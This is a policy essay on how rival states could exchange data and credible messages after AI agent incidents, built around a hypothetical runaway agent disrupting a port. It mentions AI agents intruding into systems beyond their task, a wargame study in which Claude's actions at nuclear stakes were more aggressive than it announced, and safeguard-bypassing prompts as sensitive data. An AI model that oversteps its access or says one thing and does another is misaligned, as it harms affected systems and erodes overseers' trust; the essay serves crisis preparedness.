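Rival bureaucracies can write a joint procedure by practising together. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a paper on that year's AI agent incidents, describes how Israeli and Jordanian emergency responders rehearsed for an earthquake across their border and developed a joint operating procedure for it. The paper argues that AI companies, cloud providers and regulators now need a similar procedure, because a framework that one organisation writes for itself does not bind the others. Agreeing on one is harder for AI incidents than for earthquakes, because the parties may suspect each other of causing the incident.

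In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology ran an exercise in Washington about a suspected loss of control at an AI laboratory. Participants played the State Department, the CIA and China, among others. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one of them, Peter Huang, as saying that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. He also thought it seemed impossible to write one that covered every scenario. He is probably right about a full manual, but a first message can be much more general, because the same nine lines would serve for a stolen model, a stray drone or an AI agent in a port.

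A useful rehearsal would start with a company calling outside office hours and end when an engineer in the other country blocks an address. The organisers could time each step, leave out the company's name, make one approver unreachable, and send a forged message to test whether anyone checks the code. They should also make the sender correct a mistake, since officials get little practice at that. Every message would need the word "exercise" in both languages and a separate set of keys, so that nobody mistakes the drill for a real warning.

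The wording needs a different test, which takes little time or money. Each government could give the port message to a few officials who did not help draft it, and ask them to write down what had happened, who was to blame and what they would do next. If officials in State B wrote that State A had admitted to an attack, the drafters would know which line to change.

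## What data should states agree in advance to exchange?

In the port example, State A's first message gave State B three network addresses to block. By the next morning, State B's engineers would want to know which accounts the agent had used, what it had changed and whether other copies were running. Its security services would want evidence that nobody had sent the agent on purpose. A data-exchange agreement would settle in advance how to handle such requests.

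Governments that start negotiating data exchange during an emergency are likely to finish too late. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players had to rely on what the developer chose to share, and negotiations were too slow for the crisis. If ministers can't count on records from a government-backed developer, a foreign ministry with no claim on the company will probably get less.

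### Seven kinds of data

| Data | What the recipient can do with it | Who usually holds it | Risk if the recipient is a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network indicators, such as addresses and web domains | Block the AI system and search old logs for it | Developer, hosting firm, victim | Low, because they soon go out of date |
| Account and server identifiers | Cancel the system's access and find out who rented the machines | Hosting firm, developer | Moderate, because they can expose customers and internal systems |
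| Model fingerprints (hashes) | Recognise an exact copy of a stolen model | Developer | Low, because nobody can rebuild a model from its hash |
| Timestamps | Match two sets of logs | Everyone involved | Low, though they show how long the sender took to notice |
| Action logs | Reconstruct what the system did and what its operator had asked for | Developer or operator | High, because they can contain working attack methods |
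| Known weaknesses | Close the gap that let the system in | Developer, software maker | High until someone has fixed them |
| Shutdown steps | Stop any remaining copies | Developer, hosting firm | Moderate, because the same steps might disable legitimate systems |

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one number in a file produces a completely different one. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer can send the hash abroad, and foreign investigators can check a suspicious file against it without seeing the developer's model. But a thief can easily defeat this check by retraining the model slightly or compressing it to run on cheaper machines, since either changes the hash. Hashes of weights also don't help a victim who has only the traces of an agent that ran on somebody else's servers.

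Between rivals, hashing the agent's logs may be more useful than hashing the model. State A could hash the full log on the first day and send State B the hash while keeping the log. If State A released the log a month later, State B could recompute the hash and check whether anyone had edited the log since. To be able to release only part of the log, State A would have to hash each entry separately, adding random characters so that State B could not identify short entries by hashing guesses. The hashes would not prove that the log was honest or complete on the first day, but they would leave State A very little time to invent one.

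Victims need logs more than any other data, but developers are least willing to hand them over. A full log of an intrusion may contain attack methods, passwords, the design of a confidential test and data taken from other victims. It is much safer to share only the task the operator gave the agent and the record of what the agent did inside the recipient's own systems, much of which the recipient can already see. In the Medicare case, the task was research on medical spending, which reveals nothing about how the model works and is more direct evidence of intent than anything else in the log.

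Timestamps are easy to share but also easy to get wrong. If the clocks on two machines differ by a few minutes, an agent may seem to have opened a file before it logged in, and investigators may start looking for a second intruder. Each side should say how accurate its clocks are.

The danger of describing a weakness depends on where it is. A mistake in State B's crane-scheduling program affects only State B, so learning about it gives State B nothing to use against anyone else. If the flaw is in software that both countries use, State A's ports may be open to the same attack. Describing a weakness in the model itself, such as a prompt that gets past its safeguards, could help anyone with access to the model misuse it.

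Shutdown steps matter mainly for models that people run on their own machines. If the developer is running the agent, the developer can stop it and only has to tell State B that it has done so. But if criminals have put copies of a downloadable model on servers in State B, State B's engineers have to shut them down themselves and need to know how.

### From the company to the foreign government

Most of this data comes from companies. In panel discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026), participants saw a growing lack of "translation capacity" between AI developers and government. The private sector has the advanced systems, but government is largely responsible for responding to a crisis. A duty officer may therefore receive a log that nobody in their office can interpret.

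The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between incident reporting, incident response and information sharing. This distinction is useful because the same log may pass through all three, under different rules each time. The Forum's members have had an information-sharing agreement since 2025. In slides for NIST, the Forum sorts the information they share into vulnerabilities, such as ways around a model's safeguards; threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break in; and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with biological weapons or hacking.

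The Forum's arrangement could warn other developers about a runaway agent within the day, but it is not part of mandatory reporting, and a foreign ministry can't rely on it. Its categories are still a useful starting point for governments. Information about threats belongs in almost any agreement between states. Descriptions of a model's capabilities would do little to help contain an incident and would help a competitor considerably, so they belong only in agreements between allies.

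The slides also warn against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. If asking a competitor whether it had seen a strange agent counted in law as proof that a company knew of an incident, the company's lawyers would tell it not to ask. Legislators could avoid this by specifying that exchanging technical indicators does not count as a report or start the deadline for one.

The American legal basis for such exchanges is uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they give the government data about cyber threats. When it lapsed in autumn 2025, companies lacked the legal clarity to share detailed threat intelligence, according to CNAS (2025). Congress revived it, but in July 2026 it still depended on short-term extensions, as CSIS's *Red Kraken* notes. The Act was also designed for victims, so it may be unclear how far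 it protects a company that reports its own agent.

Once the home government has the data, classification can prevent it from being sent abroad. If an intelligence service adds a line from its own sources to a company's log, the whole document may become secret and need a special release before another state can see it. Intelligence agencies use a tearline to separate the secret part of a report from a version that others may read. An AI incident desk could go further and write the version for other states first, using only what the company supplied.

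Export controls and data laws may block the sharing of detailed logs. *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*, in The American Conservative, reports that the US State Department decided in June 2026 to put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced model. If such controls cover technical data about a model as well as the model itself, a detailed log might need a licence, which no one could get overnight. A standing licence for incident data would remove this doubt. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval. The FBI would therefore have to send a request for such data about a stray AI agent through Beijing, even if the Chinese developer was willing to help.

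### Which office can read the data?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the obvious US candidate. The Commerce Department created it in June 2025 by renaming the US AI Safety Institute, and made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. It also assesses the security risks of American and foreign models, so its staff should be able to read an agent's log, and companies already know whom to call there. But testing models on a schedule is a different job from answering a foreign duty officer at any hour. The Treasury, not the Commerce Department, has also led the talks with China.

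The name may matter to Beijing too. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* interprets the change from "safety" to "security" in institutions' names as a shift in outlook, from a shared danger to an advantage to be won. That is a lot to infer from a name. Still, an office that publishes assessments of the risks in Chinese models will find it harder to persuade Chinese engineers that it wants their logs only to stop an agent. The Treasury could remain the point of contact for messages, with CAISI supporting it by explaining the technical content.

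Allies have the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members include the EU, the UK, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a loose network of this kind that shares information about AI risks but is not designed for political action. It recommends strengthening the network so that members can exchange information about threats in a crisis and support cross-border rapid response teams. This seems sensible for countries such as Australia, which have an institute but few advanced models of their own. The institutes would first need a legal right to companies' data.

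### The clauses of an agreement

A standing agreement needs at least seven clauses, and most of them should be different for allies and rivals. The deadlines below are examples.

| Clause | Full version for allies | Minimal version for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All seven kinds of data, including data on near misses | Network indicators, the recipient's own affected accounts, times, hashes, and whether anyone has stopped the system |
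| Deadlines | Indicators within an hour, a log extract within three days, the full log within 30 days | Indicators within an hour, and the operator's instructions within three days if a senior official agrees |
| Limits on use | Containing, investigating and preventing incidents | The same, though the sender assumes that the recipient may ignore them |
| Handling markings | Four levels, set item by item | One level, so that the recipient may pass everything to its network defenders |
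| Liability | Supplying data admits nothing | The same |
| Review | Twice a year, with engineers from the companies | Once a year, with officials and a few technical staff |
| Suspension | 90 days' notice | Either side may stop sending logs at once, but indicators continue for 90 days |

Limits on use are the hardest terms to write. The nuclear accident convention lets recipients use most data freely, but the use of AI incident data should be restricted by default because so much of it has other uses. An agreement could, for example, bar both sides from using the data to train AI systems, plan their own intrusions or give their companies a commercial advantage. Allies can enforce these limits to some extent because a breach could damage their relationship, but no one can check whether a rival's intelligence service has made a copy. A sender should therefore give a rival only data whose misuse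 it could tolerate, without relying on any promise about use.

Even when allies exchange data, it could be used against the company that reported it. Australia plans penalties for companies that are slow to notify its government, and an American developer might hesitate to give the US government a log that Australia could later use in court. One compromise would bar the Australian regulator from using the shared copy as evidence but let it demand the same records under its own powers. The company would then gain nothing by hiding an incident instead of helping to contain it, because the regulator could demand the records either way.

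Governments could borrow the Traffic Light Protocol, which cyber defenders already use, to mark how widely information may be shared. Red information is for the named recipients only. Amber information may go to others in the recipient's organisation, and to its clients if they need it to protect themselves. Green information may circulate in the wider community of defenders, and information marked clear may go to anyone. Officials are often tempted to mark information too strictly. If State A marked its three network addresses red, State B's desk could not pass them to the engineers at the port, so the engineers could not block them. Addresses to block should be green or clear by default, and an officer who wanted a stricter marking should have to say why.

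The suspension clause protects the most urgent data from a diplomatic quarrel. Russia suspended New START in 2023 but kept its promise to give notice of missile launches, and an AI agreement could likewise let states suspend some parts and keep others. In a dispute over Taiwan, for example, Beijing could show its displeasure by refusing to share logs while continuing to provide the addresses of an agent that was still running.

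A review clause is especially useful to the United States, where, as Asia Society notes, many senior officials are replaced every four years. A new team has less to relearn if it inherits a written agreement and a record of past exchanges rather than just a few personal contacts in Beijing.

### Sharing with allies is not easy either

NATO members have decades of practice at exchanging secrets and still find it difficult. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) describes a NATO-linked exercise that simulated simultaneous disruption to networks, physical systems and public information. Rotter, an observer, judged that the teams coordinated less well than a real crisis would demand. He said that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other" and that they did not always align their public statements. These failures occurred inside governments, before any question of foreign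 access arose.

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that players at another NATO exercise might begin with unusual malware on one country's network and could find its true cause only by sharing intelligence with allies. AI incidents will often be similar. If an agent enters systems in five countries, each country will have some of the evidence, but none may have enough to see that one developer's test went wrong. An agreement between allies should therefore cover what victims send as well as what the developer's country sends. Hugging Face helped OpenAI in this way when its reply about some cancelled credentials showed that OpenAI's own agents were the intruders.

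### Does sharing flaws arm the rival?

Critics of exchanging data with China reasonably worry that data shared for safety could also help developers build more capable AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that a test of how well an AI system can help with hacking could also be used to train a system to hack better. Research into the inner workings of models, which mainly aims to make them safer, has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of chips, including Chinese firms under American export controls. Both examples concern safety research rather than incidents, but the log of a successful intrusion carries a risk similar to that of the hacking test. It records step by step how an agent completed a difficult task, and developers want this kind of data for training.

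Another worry is that a software flaw Washington sent to Beijing might reach Chinese military hackers before it reached Chinese hospitals. A speaker quoted in USCC's *April 30 2026 Hearing Transcript* (2026), from the congressional commission on economic and security relations with China, said that Beijing stockpiles software flaws reported within 48 hours of discovery, uses them to strengthen its own hacking and has no duty to tell foreign organisations about them. The commission's hearings tend to attract critics of Beijing, but since 2021 Chinese rules have required software makers to report flaws to the government within two days.

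Governments can avoid much of this danger by arranging for the flaw to be fixed without describing it to each other. If an American AI agent gets into a Chinese port's network through a flaw in a widely used program, Washington can tell the program's maker, which can then issue an update to customers in both countries. Washington then only needs to tell Beijing which product to update. Skilled hackers can work out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, but they can do that with any update.

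Keeping the flaw secret is also less useful once an incident has happened. The agent has already been inside the rival's network, so investigators can study what it left behind and will probably find the flaw eventually. AI models now find such flaws quickly too, so a flaw that might once have stayed secret for years may now stay secret for only a few weeks. During those weeks, the rival doesn't know how it was attacked and is most likely to suspect the worst.

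These replies work for addresses, times, hashes and repaired flaws, but not for full action logs or for weaknesses in a model that its developer can't yet repair. Those should stay out of an agreement with a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) supports deciding what to share by type of data. It finds that the risk of advancing dangerous capabilities, exposing sensitive information or creating openings for harm depends on the area of cooperation, and that shared protocols and verification methods are relatively suitable. A common format for timestamps or a method for hashing logs clearly belongs in that group.

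The complaint that the exchange would be lopsided is harder to answer. American companies' agents have caused most of the known incidents, so Washington would at first send more than it received. But the country that sends the warning needs data back, because the victim's logs may contain the only evidence of what the agent did after its developer lost track of it. The minimal agreement could require the recipient to return the times and addresses from its own records within a few days. If Beijing took the warnings and sent nothing back, Washington would find out after one or two incidents and would have lost little by then.

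### Drafting before anyone will sign

Two rivals may be unwilling to sign even the minimal version now. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, argue that governments should still have "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks ready, along with modular agreements that they can adopt one at a time. They consider binding global rules on AI close to impossible at present because the United States and China put national advantage first, but a crisis could change that quickly by leaving less time for decisions and weakening the people who normally say no.

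Wilkinson and colleagues studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that reform after a crisis works best when it builds on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Their cases support preparation more strongly than waiting for a disaster. They acknowledge that crises don't reliably produce good rules, and they treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. An AI disaster might be even less likely than a pandemic to lead to good rules. If people had died and one government suspected an attack, it would be unwilling to sign an agreement on sharing logs with the suspect.

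A data annex is a good candidate for one of the modules because it can avoid the demand that has blocked larger agreements. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, but exchanging hashes, addresses and times requires no such access. The US–China channel of September 2026 also shows that rivals can agree on something narrow without a catastrophe prompting them, which fits the paper's concession that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas.

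A government can do much of the work alone. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises a RAND proposal for contingency planning, based on the premise that keeping options open for later engagement with China serves American interests. For data exchange, that could mean having the intelligence services, the export licensing office and the large developers clear each row of the minimal version before Beijing has shown any interest. This would mainly take officials' time and would not commit Washington to anything. The cleared list would be useful for Australia or Japan even if China never signed.

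In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam proposes that organisations exchange plans as well as data. He points out that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and barely cover how organisations would act together if prevention failed. Under his proposal, a public authority would run a registry containing a library of possible emergencies. AI laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file "if-then" plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check for gaps and conflicting plans. The scenarios could be widely available, but only those who need the plans would have access to them.

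Mengesha bases his argument for this partly on experiments about climate change, in which players must jointly contribute enough to stay clear of a catastrophic threshold. When they don't know exactly where the threshold is, their contributions collapse, even though they all want to avoid the catastrophe. He attributes the collapse to uncertainty about what others will do, which makes each player expect less cooperation and so offer less. A duty officer deciding whether to send a rival sensitive addresses is in a similar position. Sending them looks worthwhile if the officer knows that the other side plans to block the addresses and send back its own log times within six hours, but not if the other side might equally well publish or ignore them.

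The registry is mainly a domestic scheme, and much of it won't transfer to agreements between states. Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and make organisations forfeit a bond if they failed to act as promised, but nobody can impose that on China. He accepts that rivalry makes governments reluctant to share thresholds and weaknesses, and that organisations might file impressive plans they can't carry out. He would therefore begin with willing partners, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, and make procedures compatible rather than identical so that others can join later.

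Two rivals could still exchange data-sharing plans for five scenarios, such as a stolen model or an AI agent in a port. In each plan, a state would list what it would send, what it would want in return and how soon. Neither side would have to reveal its thresholds for military action or the weak points in its networks. The annual review could also check whether each side had followed its filed plans, for example whether addresses promised within an hour had arrived on time.

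## How can a message calm a rival that may not believe it?

State A's first message about the port, nine lines long, is what an honest government would send. But a government that had sent the agent on purpose could send the same message, because it too would want State B to look for a fault instead of preparing to retaliate. State B's officials know this and have to decide how much the message should change their minds.

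### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) sets out the standard model, in which a sender who knows a fact writes to a receiver who has to act on it. The further their interests diverge, the less the message can convey, and beyond a certain point the receiver does best to ignore it. After a real accident, both states want to avoid a fight, so State B would do well to believe the message. After an attack, State A would send the same message to make State B wait while the attack takes effect, so State B cannot tell from the message which has happened.

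A costly signal is an action that would cost a liar more than it would cost an honest sender. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) separates costs that a government bears immediately from costs that it bears later only if it breaks its word. State A could bear an immediate cost by shutting down a profitable system, or it could publicly promise to hand over records within a day and face embarrassment if it didn't. Paying for repairs at the port would not work as a signal, because it would cost State A the same whether or not it had attacked, and a rich attacker might think it a fair price.

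*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a scholarly disagreement about how often rivals can find a signal that works, then tests the question in laboratory experiments. Offensive realists think that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even two peaceful governments end up in conflict. Others think that a peaceful state can always find a signal that gives up enough to be credible but not so much that sending it is too risky. The second view is probably stronger for AI accidents than for disarmament, because a government can stop one agent or release part of one log without weakening its defences.

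### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a message should change a belief. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that State B's officials start by thinking there is a 30% chance that the port incident was an attack. They expect State A to send a message after 90% of accidents and 60% of attacks. The second figure is lower because the message admits that someone from State A was inside the port, which some attackers would rather hide. Once the message arrives, the chance of an attack is:

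(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.18 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 22%

It may be easier to imagine 1,000 such incidents, of which 300 are attacks and 700 are accidents:

| What State B receives | Attacks | Accidents | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message | 180 | 630 | 22% |
| Silence | 120 | 70 | 63% |
| A message with evidence that an attacker could supply only 5% of the time | 15 | 630 | 2% |

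The message alone lowers the chance from 30% to 22%, while good evidence lowers it to about 2%. Careful wording can prevent a misunderstanding, but an attacker can copy it. Once the template is clear, officials should therefore spend their time preparing evidence to send.

Silence more than doubles the suspicion because the channel makes messages routine. Without a channel, State A might send a message after only 30% of accidents and 20% of attacks. A message would still lower the estimated chance that the incident was an attack to 22%, because the ratio between the two figures is the same, but silence would raise it only to 33%. The channel therefore makes silence much more suspicious without making a message more convincing. This is a drawback for a government that is silent because it doesn't know about the incident, as Washington would have been before OpenAI noticed its stray agents.

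Evidence has a similar side effect. The last row of the table assumes that State A can always supply evidence when it reports an accident. If it can supply evidence on the first day for only half of these accidents, a message with evidence lowers the chance of an attack to about 5%, but a message without evidence raises it to 34%, because State B wonders why the evidence is missing. The two governments could prevent this by agreeing that first messages never contain evidence and that the evidence is due a day later.

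The effect also depends on what State B already believes. If the two states are in a crisis and State B is 80% sure of an attack, the message alone leaves it 73% sure, and the evidence leaves it 18% sure. Real officials may change their minds less than that. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) criticises theories that treat a signal's cost as obvious to everyone, because people interpret signals through what they already believe. The 5% in the example is State B's estimate of how often an attacker could fake the evidence, and a suspicious official might put it at 50%. State A should therefore choose evidence that State B can check for itself.

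### What an attacker would find hard to copy

Anyone can claim to have shut an agent down, but State B's engineers can check whether the agent's traffic stops at the stated minute. State A could also halt every similar agent that the company runs, including those in State A's own ports. This would make its message more convincing, because an attacker would be reluctant to disrupt its own trade. The halt would delay cargo and anger customers even if State A is honest, so it should last hours rather than weeks. State A also takes a risk, because State B will see that the shutdown has failed if a copy is still running.

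Logs are better evidence, though less conclusive than they look. An attacker would also have an accurate record of what its agent did in the port. To pass off an attack as an accident, it would have to forge the operator's instructions, and sending a hash on the first day leaves little time for that. But a patient attacker could prepare false instructions beforehand, or give an agent an innocent task that the agent was likely to carry out by breaking in. Records from before the incident are harder to fake. If State A can show that the same agent jumped the queue at one of its own ports in February, and that the port complained at the time, its claim of an accident in March is much easier to believe.

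Governments would need to collect such records routinely. In a reply published with Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao proposes logging failures of military AI by their nature and impact, including cases where a system's decision differed greatly from what its operators expected. He also wants crisis channels to include technical ways to tell a genuine failure from a hostile act, but does not say how they would work. Sharing failure records is risky because a rival could use them to defeat the weapon. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who contributed to the same exchange, warns that the openness needed to build confidence may create security weaknesses and worries about espionage. A government could reduce this risk by showing a rival only the past failures that resemble the current one.

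An offer of help is convincing if the help would undo the harm. The shipping company knows the original unloading order and can send it to the port. An attacker would not want to do that while the disruption was still useful. Sending engineers is less helpful, because State B will suspect them of spying. Under the standing agreement, help, like notifications, should not count as an admission of fault.

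Holding back forces works best against the most dangerous suspicion, that the stopped cranes are the start of a larger attack. An attacker who jammed a port to prepare for an invasion would have to move ships and troops soon afterwards. If State A keeps its fleet in harbour and postpones an exercise, State B can confirm this by satellite. The drawback is that State A is less ready if State B retaliates anyway, and its allies may feel exposed. A delay of a day or two seems acceptable in peacetime but much less so in the middle of a crisis. Sisson points out that AI-enabled weapons used to respond to an incident could also fail, which gives both sides another reason to keep those weapons under close human control until the facts are clear.

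If State A will not show its log to State B, experts from a trusted third state could read it and report only whether the agent's instructions match State A's account. But another government would then learn State A's secrets, and it might get the answer wrong or favour one side. Finding experts and clearing them to read the log could take weeks, so the rivals would have to choose the third state in advance. Agreeing to that choice would also make State A's account more believable, because a government planning to fake an accident would not want to commit itself to an outside examiner.

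State A should stop the system and restore the unloading order first. Both steps reduce the harm even if State B believes nothing it hears.

### Does an accident make people less eager to retaliate?

Experiments on retaliation suggest that the amount of harm can limit how much an explanation helps. Chu, Holmes and Traven (2020), in *Inferring Intentions from Consequences*, asked Americans about a US officer who orders an attack on a weapons facility in Iraq. The officer knows that the attack will also affect some captive civilians, or in other versions a heritage site, and does not care. Some participants read that the attack killed the civilians or destroyed the site, and others that it saved them. Among the 783 people in the main survey, 79% of those who read about a bad outcome thought the officer had caused it intentionally, compared with 36% of those who read about a good outcome. People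 who thought the order immoral were also more likely to call the result intentional.

The officer in these stories foresaw the harm and served the participants' own country, so the result does not show how people judge a rival's accident. But participants inferred intent from harm even though they had read what the officer was thinking. A foreign government has only the sender's word for what the sender was thinking, so it will probably rely even more on the harm to judge intent.

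Greater harm also leads people to want a stronger response. In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) showed Americans descriptions of cyberattacks with randomly varied details. Participants supported retaliation in kind, and wanted to go further as damage and casualties rose.

Losing a machine seems to provoke less anger than losing a person. Russia publicly ignored it when Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet that November (Lin-Greenberg, 2022, *Wargame of Drones*). To test the idea, Lin-Greenberg gave national security professionals wargame scenarios that differed only in whether the enemy had shot down an American drone or a crewed aircraft. The drone games produced less escalation, as he reports in War on the Rocks, and a survey experiment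 with military officers supported the result. An AI agent that jams cranes should therefore be easier to forgive than one that kills a crane driver, whatever the explanation. There is no reason to think people forgive a death more readily because a machine caused it.

In the wargame described in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the US president during a confrontation near Taiwan. An AI-enabled defence system on an American warship misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. In some games Beijing then denounced the United States but called for calm, and its boats moved away from the American ships. In others it claimed control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan. Which response the players saw affected their recommendations. Before the misfire, the organisers had told some teams that the system assessed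 threats correctly 95–99% of the time and others 70–85%, but this had no significant effect on the rules they proposed for using it.

These players represented the side that had fired, so the game does not show whether Beijing would have believed that the firing was an accident. It suggests that the victim's restraint can calm the side at fault, so State B has a reason to reply civilly even if it doubts the story. The accuracy result is less encouraging, because a government that deploys a system it knows to be wrong up to 30% of the time will have trouble persuading a rival that the deaths were nobody's fault.

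*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer to testing the victim's doubts, but with AI models instead of officials. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming up to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, twice by accident. Both accidents ended the game on that turn, so the player responsible had no chance to explain what had happened.

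A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents could make an action more aggressive but never less. That is a good reason not to treat two out of three as a forecast. The games still illustrate that crisis messages can help only after accidents that leave both sides time to talk.

### Abuse of the channel

A reliable record of small reports could help a government lie about a large attack. In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low stakes, which built trust. Once the games reached nuclear levels, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. A government could likewise report minor AI accidents honestly for years and then pass off a major attack as another accident. State B should not let a history of honest minor reports make it less suspicious of an incident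 that cripples a naval base.

Falsely reporting an attack as an accident is less attractive if any state that reports an accident must stop the system, restore what it can and supply the agreed records, whatever the cause. State B would allow time for this, but could respond as if to an attack if the other state did not comply. The duties should begin after the first message, or honest officials will hesitate to send it. None of this would deter a government that expected to gain a great deal from the attack, such as control of a disputed island, so State B should watch for military movements even while the records arrive on time.

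False alarms are a subtler abuse. State A could invent a runaway agent to find out how quickly State B reacts, which networks it checks and whom it alerts. It could also list a legitimate service's addresses in the alarm so that State B blocks its own suppliers. State B can protect itself by sending every acknowledgement after the same delay, such as 15 minutes, and by checking who uses an address before blocking it. It should also avoid any visible reaction it would not want a spy to see. Honest senders will sometimes be wrong, so one false alarm is weak evidence of abuse, but the annual review should count them. Kahl suggests that Washington and Beijing promise never to use AI to imitate each other's official communications, which would deal with forged alarms if both kept the promise.

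Leaders may also take more risks because they have a channel, and companies may release agents too early, as the seatbelt argument predicts. Drones are a useful comparison. In the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg explains that governments are willing to use drones in disputes because nobody is on board, and that they are less likely to retaliate if they lose one. With drones, there may be more incidents, but each is less dangerous. If an AI channel halved the chance that an incident led to fighting but also doubled the number of incidents, the overall danger would be the same.

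The channel seems unlikely to have such a large effect on companies, which think more about customers and competitors than about diplomatic hotlines. Military commanders might be more tempted. Governments can reduce the temptation by penalizing operators at home for incidents, for example by suspending an operator's permission to run agents abroad after a serious one.

### The port's first 48 hours

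Nobody has tested the sequence below. It continues the port case from the first message and assumes the two states agreed on the main steps beforehand.

| Time (UTC) | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March, 06:10 | Sends the first message | Acknowledges it at 06:25, which starts a 24-hour pause for both states |
| 06:45 | Informs its allies and State C | Checks the three addresses and blocks them |
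| 07:05 | Does not know that a second copy is running | Sees the crane schedule change again |
| 07:45 | Sends a correction and a fourth address | Blocks the fourth address |
| 08:10 | Sends the update it promised | Asks whether there are any more copies |
| 10:00 | Publishes a short statement that State B has already seen | Publishes its own statement without naming a culprit |
| 14:00 | Sends its leader's denial that the government ordered the intrusion | Acknowledges the denial without accepting it |
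| 18:00 | Sends a hash of the full log | Preserves its own logs |
| 15 March, 06:25 | Sends the operator's instructions and the log entries about the port | Returns times from its own logs and agrees to extend the pause by 24 hours |
| 16 March, 06:25 | Ends the pause and agrees on a date for a review | Does the same |

State A writes to its rival, State B, before it calls its allies. If State B's intelligence service noticed the calls about the port before hearing from State A, it might conclude that State A and its allies were preparing for war. The allies wait about half an hour, and State A should get their consent to this sequence in advance. If an ally's ports use the same agent, State A should also send that ally a bare technical warning at 06:10. State A tells the public last, but on the same morning, because dock workers can see that the cranes have stopped.

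The pause covers actions that neither side can take back. State B does not retaliate, blame State A in public or arrest the company's staff. State A does not move forces towards State B or let anyone delete the agent's records. Both may repair their networks, raise their alert level and take the no-regret measures that RAND's players discussed, as long as they tell each other about any that look threatening. Either side may end the pause at once if people die, a new attack begins or the other side's forces start to move.

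A 24-hour pause that can be renewed is better than a fixed 48-hour pause, because an attacker who wants the second day has to produce a plausible log to get it. State A sends the operator's instructions two days before the deadline suggested for rivals, because it has more to gain from the extension than from the delay.

The most dangerous moment is 07:05, when State B's engineers see the unloading order changing even though State A has reported that the agent stopped at 05:20. Some State B officials will conclude that the first message was a trick to keep them waiting. The confidence label helps a little, because State A had marked the shutdown as "reported". The correction helps more, because State A sends it ten minutes after the company finds and stops the second copy, without waiting for a complaint, and includes the 07:05 change so that State B can compare it with its own log. The correction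 does not rule out an attack, since an attacker might also admit to a second copy once it had served its purpose.

The leader's denial, sent in writing after eight hours of checks, is still a message State A could send if it were lying. But the leader's signature makes it somewhat more credible, because a leader who has signed a false denial has more to lose if the truth comes out than a duty officer who has passed on a company's mistake.

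If the two sets of times match, State B's officials may be fairly sure by the second morning that the agent was following commercial instructions. If they do not match, or State A sends nothing, State B lets the pause expire and has lost only a day. An attacker would have gained less from that day than it had hoped, because State B kept its forces on alert and blocked the addresses it knew about.

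The joint review takes place about six weeks later. Godek and Elmgren include such a review in their proposed US–China dialogue, whose working groups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. In the port case, the reviewers would check the released log entries against the hashes, find out why the company missed the second copy, and decide whether the template needs a line about copies. State A would also settle its share of the repair costs, without admitting fault.

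The review could also collect evidence that the existing experiments lack. At fixed times during the incident, a few officials in State B could privately write down how likely they thought an attack was. If their estimates stayed at 30% after the first message, jumped to 60% at 07:05 and fell only when the operator's instructions arrived, both governments would know which of their preparations had changed those estimates. State B might not want to share the figures, but it could at least tell State A which message had helped most.
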